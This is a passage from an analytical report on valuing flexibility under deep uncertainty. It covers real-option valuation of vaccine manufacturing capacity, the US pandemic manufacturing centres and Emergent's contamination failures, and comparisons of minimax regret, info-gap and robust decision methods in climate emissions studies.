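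For preparedness, the principle does not simply favour delay, because deaths in an outbreak are as irreversible as spending on a factory. According to *Placing a value on increased flexible vaccine manufacturing capacity for future pandemics* (Newall, Beutels and colleagues, 2023), constructing, equipping and validating a new vaccine plant takes several years, so a government without one must pay for it in advance if it wants to wait for the virus before choosing a vaccine. The principle therefore supports a flexible plant over one tied to a single virus, but it does not show that either is worth its price.

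### Market prices and stated probabilities

Traders can price an option without agreeing on any probabilities. Suppose borrowing is free and a share that costs 100 today will be worth either 150 or 50 next year. An option to buy the share for 100 next year will pay either 50 or nothing. An investor can get the same result by borrowing 25, adding 25 of her own and buying half a share. After repaying the loan, she has 50 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. The option must therefore cost 25, or traders could profit from the difference. Someone who thinks the share has an 80% chance of rising expects the option to pay 40 on average, and someone who puts the chance at 30% expects 15, but both face the same price.

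This works because the share already has a market price. No market trades a security that pays out when an unknown hazard arrives, so a government valuing a flexible factory this way has no price to start from. It has to either state a probability of needing the factory or compare plans by a rule that uses no probabilities.

Drug development falls somewhere between the two. Engelen and Cassimon (2025), in *The role of the right valuation method*, combined market data with stated success rates to ask what price a vaccine maker needs. Campaigners had accused the Danish company Bavarian Nordic of charging too much for its mpox vaccine, citing prices from $55 to $141 a dose. The calculation itself concerns an invented vaccine with a market of 100 million doses, which has to pass through these phases:

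| Phase | Year it starts | Cost ($ million) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 0 | 9 | 98% |
| Preclinical tests | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Clinical trial I | 2 | 13 | 88% |
| Clinical trial II | 3 | 33 | 45% |
| Clinical trial III | 5 | 86 | 72% |
| Approval | 8 | 42 | 95% |
| Launch | 9 | 35 | 100% |

The vaccine has about a 24% chance of reaching the market, where it would bring in $350 million at $3.50 a dose. Weighted by probability and discounted at 10% a year, the sales are worth about $35 million today and the costs about $74 million. The project has an expected loss of $38.3 million, and the company needs $7.28 a dose to break even.

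That conventional calculation already lets the company stop when a trial fails, since it counts the cost of each phase only if the vaccine gets that far. But it ignores the company's right to stop because the market has shrunk. Engelen and Cassimon model this right as a compound option, in which paying for one phase buys the right to pay for the next. They assume the project's value fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 72% a year. The right to start is then worth $7.6 million against a cost of $9 million, and the break-even price is only $3.78. The subsidy needed on 100 million doses falls from $378 million to $28 million.

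The fall depends on the assumed fluctuation. In an option model, greater uncertainty about sales makes the project more attractive, because the company keeps the gains if the market grows and can abandon the project if it shrinks. Engelen and Cassimon suggest that readers without a company's own figures estimate the fluctuation from drug companies' past performance, traded options on their shares or experts' judgement. But sales of a vaccine against a disease that may never appear depend mainly on whether an outbreak occurs, and drug companies' share prices contain little information about the chance of an outbreak.

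A buyer may also struggle to use the lower price in negotiations. Engelen and Cassimon cite a survey of large Scandinavian companies in which 6% used real options and 74% used conventional net present value. A company that uses net present value will refuse $3.78, even if the option model is sound. The model also gives the company's break-even price, which may be far below what the vaccine is worth to the public.

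### What a factory needs in order to switch

A vaccine "platform" is a technology for making vaccines against different diseases with the same process, raw materials, staff and quality tests. To switch an RNA vaccine to a new disease, for example, the manufacturer changes the genetic sequence that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus. Traditional vaccines that contain a killed or weakened virus are harder to switch, because developers have to work out a separate process for each virus. *mRNA and Next-Generation Vaccine Platforms for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* reports that developing an mRNA flu vaccine takes weeks, while flu vaccines grown in chicken eggs take months and depend on the supply of eggs.

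Newall and colleagues point out that RNA plants are also small and have low fixed costs, though their raw materials are expensive. This makes them well suited to being held as an option, because the owner pays little to keep a plant available and pays most of the cost only when using it.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccines, wants a vaccine to be ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days after a new pandemic pathogen is recognised. *The Platform Readiness Dashboard* (2025), by CEPI staff, lists what a vaccine platform needs to meet this goal. Manufacturers must be able to replace the antigen, the part of the pathogen that the vaccine shows to the immune system, without redesigning the process. They also need trained staff, a compliant factory, secure raw materials and laboratories that can test each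 batch. It helps if regulators have already licensed another vaccine made the same way.

CEPI scores each requirement green, yellow or red, or grey if nobody can judge it yet. For an unlisted hazard, some important requirements have to stay grey, such as whether the platform has ever worked against that family of viruses or protects the people most at risk. A flexible vaccine factory can be used only against diseases that its type of vaccine can prevent.

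Newall and colleagues therefore see a case for maintaining several kinds of capacity, even if RNA is the fastest. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues illustrate why with six Covid-19 vaccines that were in late trials by August 2020. The four most likely to succeed individually, three of which used inactivated virus, had a 63% chance of yielding at least one success. Replacing one of the inactivated-virus vaccines with an mRNA vaccine raised that chance to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine was less likely to succeed by itself, because vaccines of the same type tend to fail together.

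### Research on whole families of viruses

A government can also buy options in the form of knowledge. In prototype-pathogen research, scientists study one member of a virus family in the hope that the results will apply to a relative that has not yet appeared. They might learn which antigen to use, develop animal models for testing vaccines, or find out what kind of immune response protects people. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian, 2021) argues that funders undervalue this work when they pay for vaccines one pathogen at a time, because much of the benefit goes to future vaccines against other pathogens.

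Some common incentives, such as advance purchase commitments, make this worse. Under such a commitment, a funder promises to buy doses of a vaccine if a company develops it. If the vaccine stops an outbreak early, the funder needs few doses and the company earns little. Monrad and colleagues want payments to reflect the full social value of the research, including milestones that may never lead to a licensed product.

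Their main evidence is Covid-19. Before the pandemic, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had found two small changes that hold the spike protein of the MERS virus, a related coronavirus, in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson used the same changes in their Covid-19 vaccines. Oxford researchers had tested a MERS vaccine in people that used the same carrier virus as the later AstraZeneca vaccine, and the safety data helped them start large trials sooner. The first patients outside trials received vaccines less than a year after scientists sequenced the new virus.

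The earlier research clearly saved time, but it is hard to say how much. Monrad and colleagues also attribute the speed to unprecedented investment and the very high number of infections, which let trials produce results quickly. MERS was also a fortunate choice of prototype, because a government that had funded similar work on another virus family would have learned much less about Covid-19. Prototype research therefore falls between generic preparedness and a bet on one danger. It may help against an unlisted virus, but only if scientists have studied a related one.

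The option to manufacture vaccines was much weaker than the option to design them. Glennerster and colleagues report that nine months after regulators approved the vaccines, fewer than half of the world's people, and fewer than 8% of people in Africa, had received one. The main obstacle was limited supply.

### Estimates of what spare capacity is worth

Glennerster and colleagues report estimates for a global programme that would keep enough spare capacity to make 24 billion vaccine doses a year. With further construction during a pandemic, this would be enough to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year to maintain. It would avert $539 billion in losses and save $32 billion that governments would otherwise spend on building capacity during a pandemic. If these benefits are present values and the upkeep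 is discounted at 5% a year, the programme would cost about $160 billion in total, so it would be worthwhile even if the benefits were a third of the estimate.

The estimate depends on stated probabilities. Researchers fitted a statistical distribution to the severity of nearly 500 epidemics since 1600, and used 20 years of recent data to estimate how often epidemics begin. Combining these with the costs of past outbreaks gives an expected loss from pandemics of about $700 billion a year. This method is reasonable for natural diseases, but old epidemics provide little information about viruses that people might design, and none about hazards that are not diseases.

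Newall and colleagues prefer to keep spare production lines in factories that make routine vaccines, with stockpiles to protect the routine supply in an emergency. They warn that in an idle plant, staff lose their skills and equipment loses value. Governments can also pay manufacturers a retainer to keep the right to expand capacity. Germany signed contracts of this kind with five manufacturers in 2022.

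Health services usually decide whether to buy a routine vaccine by comparing its price with how much disease it prevents. McElwee and Newall note in *The Value of Flexible Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity* that a vaccine from a flexible factory earns nothing extra for making the country better prepared. Newall and colleagues suggest that rich countries could pay more for such vaccines if the contracts guarantee access to the factory in an emergency, but they admit that there has been very little research on how much more.

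### The parallel with Dutch water works

The Dutch have tried to quantify the value of flexibility in water infrastructure, where engineers build dikes, dams and locks that last for decades without knowing how far rivers and seas will rise. In *Reële opties en de waarde van flexibiliteit bij natte infrastructuur* (real options and the value of flexibility for water infrastructure), Bos and Zwaneveld warn that planners who ignore flexibility may mistakenly choose rigid projects.

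In *Building Bridges*, presented at a 2022 conference, Schöttler, Van der Pol and colleagues drew lessons from this work for vaccines. They recommend that planners first define the decision and how its circumstances might change, then look for flexibility in the project's timing, size and technology and in the information they could collect. Planners would next test each option under different scenarios and, finally, estimate its value as a rough indication. Keeping the estimate rough is sensible because a precise option value can hide the fact that a probability behind it was guessed.

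Schöttler and colleagues say there will be "no regret" in including an option that is beneficial in every scenario. This condition is much stricter than minimax regret. A standby factory cannot meet it, because in a year with no outbreak the government pays for something it does not use.

In 2020 the Dutch member of parliament Hayke Veldman submitted a memorandum proposing that the government use real option value to assess new vaccines, with special attention to pandemics, according to the University of Groningen's *Availability of vaccines and antibiotics using real option value*. *Benefits and limitations of real options analysis* (Kind, Baayen and Botzen, 2018) applied the same method to dikes along a whole river branch, but said that flood managers hardly use it in practice.

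Differences in timing also weaken the comparison. A dike manager can watch river levels for years before deciding whether to build higher, but a health ministry may learn that a virus is dangerous only a few weeks before the damage becomes severe. The ministry's option is therefore worth much less if the factory is slow to respond.

### The American centres that stood idle

The United States bought an option of this kind in 2012, after vaccines for the 2009 flu pandemic arrived too late for many people. The health department signed contracts for three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing, run by Emergent in Baltimore, Novartis in North Carolina and the Texas A&M University System. In a fact sheet, the department's preparedness office, ASPR (2012), promised flexible capacity against any threat, "known or unknown". The contracts also contained options in the legal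 sense. The award notice in SAM Daily (2012) lists 24 one-year option periods each for Emergent and Novartis, running to 2037.

In *National Preparedness* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, could not yet judge the programme's results. By the time GAO published *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the government had provided about $400 million for buildings, equipment and training, and was closing the programme.

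The sites were supposed to be able to supply at least 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic. In ordinary years they were to help other manufacturers develop and produce drugs and vaccines, which would keep their staff in practice. But in 2018 an internal review found that two of the centres were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. Before Covid-19, government orders for the whole programme averaged about $4 million a year. Officials told GAO that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year, so the orders covered less than a twentieth of the cost of keeping three ready.

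GAO found several reasons for this neglect. The department's budgets for 2018 to 2020 contained no money for upkeep. The agency in charge avoided certifying centres as ready, because it would then have owed them fees it could not pay. Other manufacturers hesitated to rent the space, partly because they feared the government would force them out in an emergency. This last problem is hard to avoid, because the government's right to take over the factory makes it useful for preparedness but also drives away the customers who would keep it working.

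Much of this account comes from officials and companies with an interest in blaming the budget, but the low orders and unused capacity support it. Flu vaccine factories elsewhere had similar trouble. *From Global Insights to Local Action* describes a World Health Organization programme that supported manufacturers in 14 countries between 2006 and 2016. Nine countries licensed vaccines, but several manufacturers later reduced production, mothballed their plants or closed them because too few people wanted seasonal flu vaccines. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* finds that the world's capacity to make pandemic flu vaccine depends mainly on seasonal sales.

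### Contamination in Baltimore

When Covid-19 arrived, the US government paid more than $750 million to reserve capacity at the two centres still in the programme. Emergent's Baltimore plant began making ingredients for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, although inspectors had found serious faults there in April 2020.

*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the congressional Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes what followed. Emergent acknowledged in summer 2020 that most of its temporary employees had little or no experience in pharmaceuticals. After repeated contamination, AstraZeneca sent experts, who concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In March 2021, Emergent told the government that it had contaminated vaccine with material from the other product on the site. Production stopped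 from April to July, and the government ended the contract that November, after paying $330 million.

The staff report counted nearly 400 million destroyed doses. Three months later, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the total to 525 million because doses made after the pause had also failed inspection. Still, regulators had released more than 180 million doses from the plant.

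GAO attributes the centres' difficulties to lack of practice. Making small batches for clinical trials had not prepared them for national-scale production, and without regular work they could not recruit and keep enough experienced staff. But Emergent had received $32 million of the $33 million in orders before the pandemic, so idleness can't be the whole explanation. The congressional investigators found that an executive had warned senior colleagues about poor quality systems for years, and that employees removed warning tags from suspect batches just before an inspection. More money for upkeep would probably have helped, but only if managers were willing to act on the warnings and the government was willing to replace those who did not.

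### The cancelled mRNA projects

Governments can also give up an option deliberately. In August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., decided to end nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research. Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways and that other platforms deserved the money. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad calls the decision a dangerous reversal that puts millions of lives at risk.

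Even if Kennedy were right about current vaccines for flu and Covid-19, the option could still be valuable, because a platform that performs modestly against familiar viruses may be able to produce the first vaccine against a new one. How much the cancellation reduced preparedness depends on whether private companies continue the work and whether the replacement technologies can switch products as quickly.

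The signs since then have been mixed. BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* reports that a federal court has blocked Kennedy's moves to overhaul vaccine policy, though such a ruling does not by itself restore cancelled research contracts. The government's infectious-disease institute, whose plans had included prototype-pathogen research, told staff to remove references to biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. The change is weak evidence about the institute's laboratory work, but it suggests that preparedness has become a lower priority.

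Commercial use of mRNA has expanded. In August 2026, US regulators approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. Lupkin (2026), in *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot*, had reported that it could become the first of its kind on the market. Glennerster and colleagues had recommended subsidising mRNA flu vaccines to give manufacturers a reason to move away from egg-based production. If enough people choose the new vaccine each winter, its sales could help pay for factories that can switch products in a pandemic. But Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*, expects that scepticism about mRNA and the timing of decisions on which flu strains to include will limit the vaccine's impact.

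### Adding a right to generic preparedness

We can use the same idea to add a plan, G+, to the loss table. Under G+, the government pays for generic preparedness (G) and spends 4 more on the right to build a targeted countermeasure after a danger appears. Building it costs another 10 and removes a fraction s of the 50 units of damage that G leaves.

If danger comes and s is above 0.2, the right is worth 50s − 10. If s is 0.2 or less, the countermeasure saves no more than it costs, so the government does not build it and the right is worth nothing. The table compares total losses with those of G and of bets on both named dangers (AB).

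| State | G | G+ if s ≤ 0.2 | G+ if s = 0.6 | G+ if s = 0.9 | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger A or B | 65 | 69 | 49 | 34 | 30 |
| Unlisted hazard | 65 | 69 | 49 | 34 | 120 |
| No danger | 15 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 20 |

If the stated probability that some danger will come is p, the right is worth p × (50s − 10). At s = 0.6 this is 20p, so the right is worth paying 4 for if p is above 20%. The government does not need to know which danger is coming, or even whether anyone has listed it, as long as s is the same for every danger.

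Valuing the right does require an estimate of p. If s is 0.6 and ministers can only say that p is between 10% and 50%, the right is worth between 2 and 10, so they cannot tell whether it is worth paying 4. They can avoid estimating p by adding G+ to the table as another row and applying minimax regret. If the table includes the unlisted hazard, G+ is the minimax regret choice when s is above 0.28.

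Even when ministers are certain of their list and the unlisted hazard is left out, G+ wins under minimax regret if s is above 0.78. It is the first plan with generic preparedness to beat AB in that case. At s = 0.9, its regret is 14 if A or B arrives and 19 in a quiet year, while AB's regrets are 10 and 20. G+'s largest regret is therefore only 1 lower than AB's, and that advantage would disappear if the right cost more than 5.

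### How fast the countermeasure has to be

The value of s depends mostly on speed. Suppose a danger does its damage evenly over T months, and a countermeasure that blocks a fraction e of the damage reaches everyone after L months. Then

s = e × (1 − L/T)

If the damage lasts 24 months and the countermeasure blocks 90% of it, a delay of eight months gives s = 0.6. With a delay of almost 19 months, s falls to 0.2 and the right is worthless. For G+ to beat AB on the listed hazards alone, the countermeasure has to reach everyone within about 97 days. CEPI's target is almost the same length, but it covers only the time until a vaccine is ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture, not the additional time needed to vaccinate people.

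The first Covid-19 vaccines took nearly a year. With a 12-month delay, s is 0.45, even if everyone receives the vaccine on the first day. The right is then worth 12.5 if danger comes, and pays for itself only if the chance of danger is above 32%. Real epidemics come in waves, so the loss from a delay could be larger or smaller than this. No vaccine factory is fast enough for a danger that does all its damage in a few weeks. AI could shorten the time it takes to design a defence, but also the time an attacker needs.

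These figures also assume that the factory works. Suppose the government neglects the factory, spends 10 on a countermeasure after a danger appears, and then has to discard the product, as happened with much of Emergent's output. The total loss is 79, compared with 65 under G. If s would otherwise be 0.6 and the chance of danger is 50%, buying the right makes sense only if the factory is more than 60% likely to work.

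Minimax regret gives this possibility much more weight. If planners add a state in which danger A arrives and the factory fails, G+ has a regret of 59 in that state, and G becomes the best choice again, with a largest regret of 45. Because minimax regret doesn't depend on how likely failure is, better maintenance can't change this choice unless it makes planners confident enough to leave failure out of the states they consider.

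Governments can test a factory before they need it, which they cannot do with an unlisted hazard. They could order the factory to switch products every year, time the change and inspect the result. Officials told GAO that a centre's abilities were hard to assess when it had no product to make, so the small orders before Covid-19 also left the government unsure what the centres it had paid for could do.

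## Climate policy with an unknown threshold: several methods on one problem

Except for the comparison that Britain's electricity operator commissioned, each case so far applies one method to one decision, so it cannot show whether another method would have led to different advice. Climate researchers have applied several of the methods to much the same question of how fast the world should cut greenhouse gas emissions. In some of these studies, emissions can also trigger an abrupt change if they pass an unknown threshold.

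Many of the studies use versions of DICE, a model of the world economy and climate that the economist William Nordhaus developed in 1992. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* sets out its structure. The economy produces output and emits carbon dioxide, the gas warms the planet, and the warming destroys a share of output. A planner chooses what fraction of emissions to eliminate in each period, which also costs a share of output, and looks for the path with the greatest total welfare, counting later welfare for less. At a warming of T degrees, the share of output lost is

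1 − 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where π₁ and π₂ are numbers that economists estimate. This curve has no jumps, so standard DICE has no place for an abrupt change.

### An ocean current that might collapse

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) applied robust decision making (RDM) and info-gap analysis to a single emissions problem in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*. They used a version of the DICE climate-economy model in which the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, collapses at great economic cost if atmospheric carbon dioxide passes an uncertain threshold. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* gives details from a 2011 draft. The researchers tested four strategies in 2,662 futures, which differed in four uncertain inputs. The analysis also allowed for people learning about the threshold over time.

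The two methods led to "similar but not identical" recommendations. According to Hall and colleagues, the methods differ in how they order the steps of the analysis, treat losses and gains, and handle imprecise information about probabilities.

An invented example shows how such differences can matter. Suppose slow emissions cuts cost 10 units and let carbon dioxide peak at 600 parts per million, while fast cuts cost 30 and hold the peak to 500. A collapse of the circulation does 50 units of damage. Under a third strategy, the government starts with fast cuts but relaxes them if research shows that they don't affect whether the circulation collapses. Relaxing them reduces their cost to 18. The table gives the total losses.

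| Strategy | Threshold below 500 | Threshold from 500 to 600 | Threshold above 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Fast cuts | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Fast cuts with a review | 68 | 30 | 18 |

An info-gap planner might first compare slow and fast cuts, using an estimated threshold of 700 and a maximum acceptable loss of 40. Slow cuts keep the loss within 40 as long as the threshold is at least 600, so the estimate can be too high by up to 100. The planner chooses fast cuts because they stay within the limit down to a threshold of 500, which allows an error of up to 200.

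An RDM analyst who defines failure by regret finds that slow cuts fail only if the threshold is between 500 and 600. If it is below 500, the circulation collapses under either plan, and slow cuts save money. Fast cuts are better by 30 inside the 500–600 range and worse by 20 outside it, so their expected loss is lower only if the threshold has more than a 40% chance of being in that range. Ministers who put that chance at 25% would choose slow cuts.

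Both analysts agree that the plans fail at 500 and 600. They reach different answers because the info-gap planner ignores the 20 units that fast cuts waste outside that range. Above 600, the loss stays within the limit even with the waste, and below 500 it exceeds the limit under either plan.

The review removes most of the disagreement. At a tolerated loss of 40, fast cuts with a review are as robust as fast cuts alone, and they beat slow cuts on expected loss once the chance of the middle range exceeds about 21%. Ministers who put that chance at 25% would now agree with the info-gap planner that the government should start fast. This result assumes that scientists can locate the threshold before the world crosses it, which may be optimistic. Hall and colleagues also allowed for learning, which may partly explain why their two methods gave similar advice.

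### How much the agreement is worth

The agreement is less definite than it sounds. According to the 2011 draft, neither method provides "a strict ranking" of the options, and both summarise trade-offs for decision makers to judge, so readers of similar summaries can still prefer different options. Lempert helped develop RDM and Hall had published on info-gap analysis with Ben-Haim, so the team applying the methods knew them well but also had some reason to present both favourably.

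Sniedovich objected that the draft misdescribes info-gap analysis, because Ben-Haim tells planners in his books to choose the most robust option. Info-gap analysis does favor the most robust option for any single requirement, but which option that is can change as the requirement changes. Sniedovich also asked for the function that converts each strategy and future into an outcome, to check the results. Hall replied that a computer program described in another paper generated the outcomes, but Sniedovich could not find the necessary details in that paper.

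His best point is that a computer can examine every outcome, because four strategies in 2,662 futures produce only 10,648. The analysts therefore do not need to start from one estimate and work outwards, as in info-gap analysis. In a 2009 paper with Harvey, Hall had justified starting from the estimate by assuming that values become less likely the further they are from it. This assumption is reasonable for many estimates, but it reintroduces the judgement about likelihood that info-gap analysis is supposed to avoid. Analysts who check every future still have to decide how far the grid extends.

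McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, also added a threshold to DICE and compared expected utility with more cautious rules. They called a strategy robust if it gave up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases, and tried two rules from finance that give bad outcomes extra weight. The more robust strategies typically involved spending more on cutting emissions in the near term than the strategy with the highest expected utility.

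An ordinary expected-value calculation can also recommend much faster cuts if the model includes the danger. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes an extension of DICE with five interacting tipping events, including the collapse of the Atlantic circulation and the loss of the Greenland ice sheet. Adding them multiplied the initial social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm from one more unit of emissions, by nearly eight. In such models the chance of tipping in a given period is

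p = 1 − exp(−λ × (T − T₀))

when the warming T is above a safe level T₀, and zero otherwise. The result therefore depends on a stated value for λ, the rate at which danger grows with warming. Once a single tipping event has happened, the social cost of carbon drops sharply, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. The first column of the table above has the same feature. If the threshold is below 500, fast cuts waste money on a collapse that happens anyway.

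### Six climate models and seven discount rates

Other researchers have applied minimax regret by treating each rival climate model as a possible state of the world. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad did this with six prominent models in a 2021 study, which they describe in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022). They compared six policies, each the best choice if a different one of the models was correct, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

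Climate scientists usually average the models' projections instead. But there is no compelling reason to weight the models equally, and a model that reproduces past records well may still predict the future climate badly. Minimax regret doesn't require weights. The 2021 study is more an illustration of the method than a policy recommendation, because each calculation used fixed costs for warming and for cutting emissions.

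DeCanio and colleagues then added uncertainty about the discount rate, which determines how much future costs count today. They explain it with a formula by the economist Frank Ramsey:

δ = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the welfare of later generations, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. Growth is a matter of fact, but ρ and η are partly ethical choices. Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1% a year and favoured rapid emissions cuts, while Nordhaus set it at 3% and favoured slower ones. Welfare a century from now counts for about 90% as much as welfare today at Stern's rate, and about 5% as much at Nordhaus's.

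The 2022 study combined the six climate models with discount rates from 1% to 7%, which gave 42 states. It compared 43 policies, one designed for each state and one with no emissions cuts. The minimax regret results pointed to a fairly low discount rate of 2%. The policies chosen by minimax regret kept warming below 2°C above the 1900–1910 level for most of the weights that the study gave to costs and damage. A planner who relied on one model and one of the higher rates would cut emissions more slowly.

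The way the study measures regret may partly explain why a low rate won. Each regret is a present value calculated at its state's own discount rate. A loss of 1 unit a year for ever is worth 100 units today at 1%, but only about 14 at 7%. Money wasted on unnecessary cuts in the next few years has roughly the same present value at any of these rates, while damage in later centuries has a large present value at low rates and almost none at high ones. Weak policies therefore tend to have their largest regrets in the low-rate states, and minimax regret depends on the largest regrets. Also, no future observation will show which ethical values were correct, so a planner might never learn that there was anything to regret.

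### A hundred versions of the future

The broadest of these studies appeared in July 2026. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 model structures by combining published components:

- five projections of population, economic growth and emissions
- two climate models
- two assumptions about when technology can start removing more carbon dioxide than people emit, either 2050 or 2100
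- five estimates of the economic damage from warming

Each structure counted as a state. The researchers found the best emissions path for each, averaging over the uncertain numbers within it, and then tested all 100 paths in all 100 states.

The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths get there later, and about 30% only after 2100. Under the minimax-regret path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the states and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and state, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as much as 5°C. The minimax-regret path is also stricter than those derived from approximations of two well-known single models, DICE-2023 and GIVE.

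For comparison, they gave all 100 structures equal probability and found the path with the highest expected welfare. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years after the minimax regret path.

A cautious path is better because emitting too much causes much more regret than emitting too little. A path that emits about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best path for the state that occurs has about four times the average regret, and about fifteen times the maximum regret, of a path that emits 500 billion tonnes less than the best path.

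Most of the highest regrets come from states that use a damage estimate by Burke and colleagues, in which warming slows economic growth. The other four estimates reduce output in a given year without affecting later growth. Slower growth compounds, so a fall from 2% to 1% a year would leave the economy 39% smaller after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

As with Britain's capacity target, the result may therefore depend on a few extreme entries on the list. The estimate by Burke and colleagues also gives absurd results over long periods. With enough warming, the economies of cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland eventually grow to thousands of times their projected size. Rennels and colleagues had to cap these gains at 500%. Warming may still have a lasting effect on growth, but an estimate that needs such a correction is a weak basis for choosing between 2050 and 2080.

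### Does regret explain the thirty years?

Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster cuts to the change from maximising expected welfare to avoiding regret. One of their own checks makes this doubtful, because they found that the path with the smallest average regret also reaches zero emissions in 2050.

Choosing the smallest average regret amounts to choosing the highest average welfare, as it did for the Bayesian planners in the electricity case. The equal-probability calculation also maximizes average welfare, so a different attitude to regret cannot explain why the two calculations give dates nearly thirty years apart.

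The more likely explanation is that they were applied to different sets of paths. The equal-probability path could take any feasible shape, whereas the regret calculations were limited to the 100 candidates. Each candidate was the best path for a single state, so the list may have contained few good compromises.

The earlier British capacity example shows how this can happen. The best targets for its mild and severe scenarios are about 46 and 50 gigawatts. A planner limited to these two targets chooses 50, whether she uses minimax regret or equal probabilities. If she can choose any target, equal probabilities give 49.0 and minimax regret gives 48.4. Comparing the restricted minimax regret choice of 50 with the unrestricted equal-probability choice of 49.0 would make minimax regret look more cautious, although in this example it is less cautious when any target is allowed.

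The climate result might hold even if the researchers searched all feasible paths for the smallest maximum regret, because its regrets are so lopsided. Until someone does that search, the thirty years reflect both the restricted list and the rule. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues compared two water-planning methods that differ in a similar way. In their info-gap analysis, planners specify the strategies beforehand, while in robust optimisation an algorithm searches for them.

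Comparing paths by the date they reach zero emissions may also exaggerate the difference. The equal-probability path falls behind mainly in the second half of the century, and a path that eliminates most emissions by 2050 could take decades to eliminate the rest without adding much warming. Rennels and colleagues note that peak warming depends on total emissions, not the date they end.

One of the study's two other important limits is that every path stays fixed until 2300, whatever people learn in the meantime. Marangoni et al. (2021) let policy respond to observed temperatures in an extended version of DICE and found that this strongly reduces high regrets. Adjusting policy protects against overspending if the climate turns out to be less sensitive to emissions, and against excessive warming if it is more sensitive. The review in the threshold example similarly gives a planner less reason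 to fear either mistake.

The study also largely leaves out abrupt climate changes. Its sea-level component allows for rapid loss of Antarctic ice, but Rennels and colleagues leave tipping points for future work. Their regret calculations and the threshold study by Hall and colleagues both concern emissions, but they therefore test the methods on different sets of futures.

### Agreement on an incomplete list

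If several methods recommend the same option for a given list of futures, the choice of method matters little for that list, but their agreement cannot show whether the list is complete. In the loss table for dangers A and B, maximin and minimax regret both choose generic preparedness (G) when the unlisted hazard is included, and both choose bets on the two named dangers (AB) when it is left out.

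The same problem affects the climate studies. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Manski, who helped run the analysis of six climate models, writes with Dominitz that nothing justifies thinking one of the six is correct. Perhaps no model proposed so far is fully accurate. On climate policy, *Decision-making under model misspecification* similarly describes models as simplifications that are necessarily wrong. Going from six models to 100 combinations covers more possibilities, but all 100 would share any error in the components they have in common. For instance, both assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions come from the 2016 version of DICE.

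Methods can also differ in when they use judgements about likelihood, which a comparison of their final advice does not reveal. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* compares RDM with a full probabilistic analysis of whether to pay for an early upgrade against rising seas. The probabilistic analysts collect all judgements about likelihood at the start and base their recommendation on them. In this case they advised against the early upgrade because its expected cost was higher. An official who disagrees with one of the probabilities has to repeat the calculation, whereas RDM leaves such judgements until the end, as in the terrorism insurance study.

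None of these comparisons can show whether the advice was good, because the world will follow only one emissions path and most of the consequences will arrive after the people who chose it have died. Practical experience is scarce even in adaptation planning, where results should come sooner. *Lost in Projection*, a review of climate risk assessments, found only two (about 8%) that integrated deep uncertainty into adaptation decisions. One was from Gibraltar, where planners based future action on the territory's vulnerability instead of the expected effects of a single emissions scenario.

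Climate planners at least have models they can vary. According to DeCanio and colleagues, all climate models use the same equations for the large-scale movement of the atmosphere. They differ in how they solve the equations and how they approximate processes scientists do not fully understand, such as cloud formation. Researchers can also check the models against measurements. Rennels and colleagues set both of their climate models to match an estimated warming of 0.87°C for the decade from 2006 to 2015.

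Even so, the largest differences in regret came from the economic damage of warming and from projections of population, growth and emissions, for which researchers have no equations comparable to those of physics. For a technology that nobody has invented, almost everything is uncertain in this way. An analyst can still try different values for the fraction of damage that generic measures prevent, or for the share of damage that comes from listed dangers, but no known mechanism or measurement rules out any of those values.

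Some novel hazards are closer to the climate case than others. Researchers understand in general how infections pass from person to person, so they could build 100 models of an engineered virus by varying how easily it spreads, how long people remain infectious and how many of them die. If the methods agreed across those models, a health ministry could use the result to plan for vaccines and hospital beds, but not to prepare for a hazard that isn't an infection.

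## A 2026 proposal for counting dangers that nobody has listed

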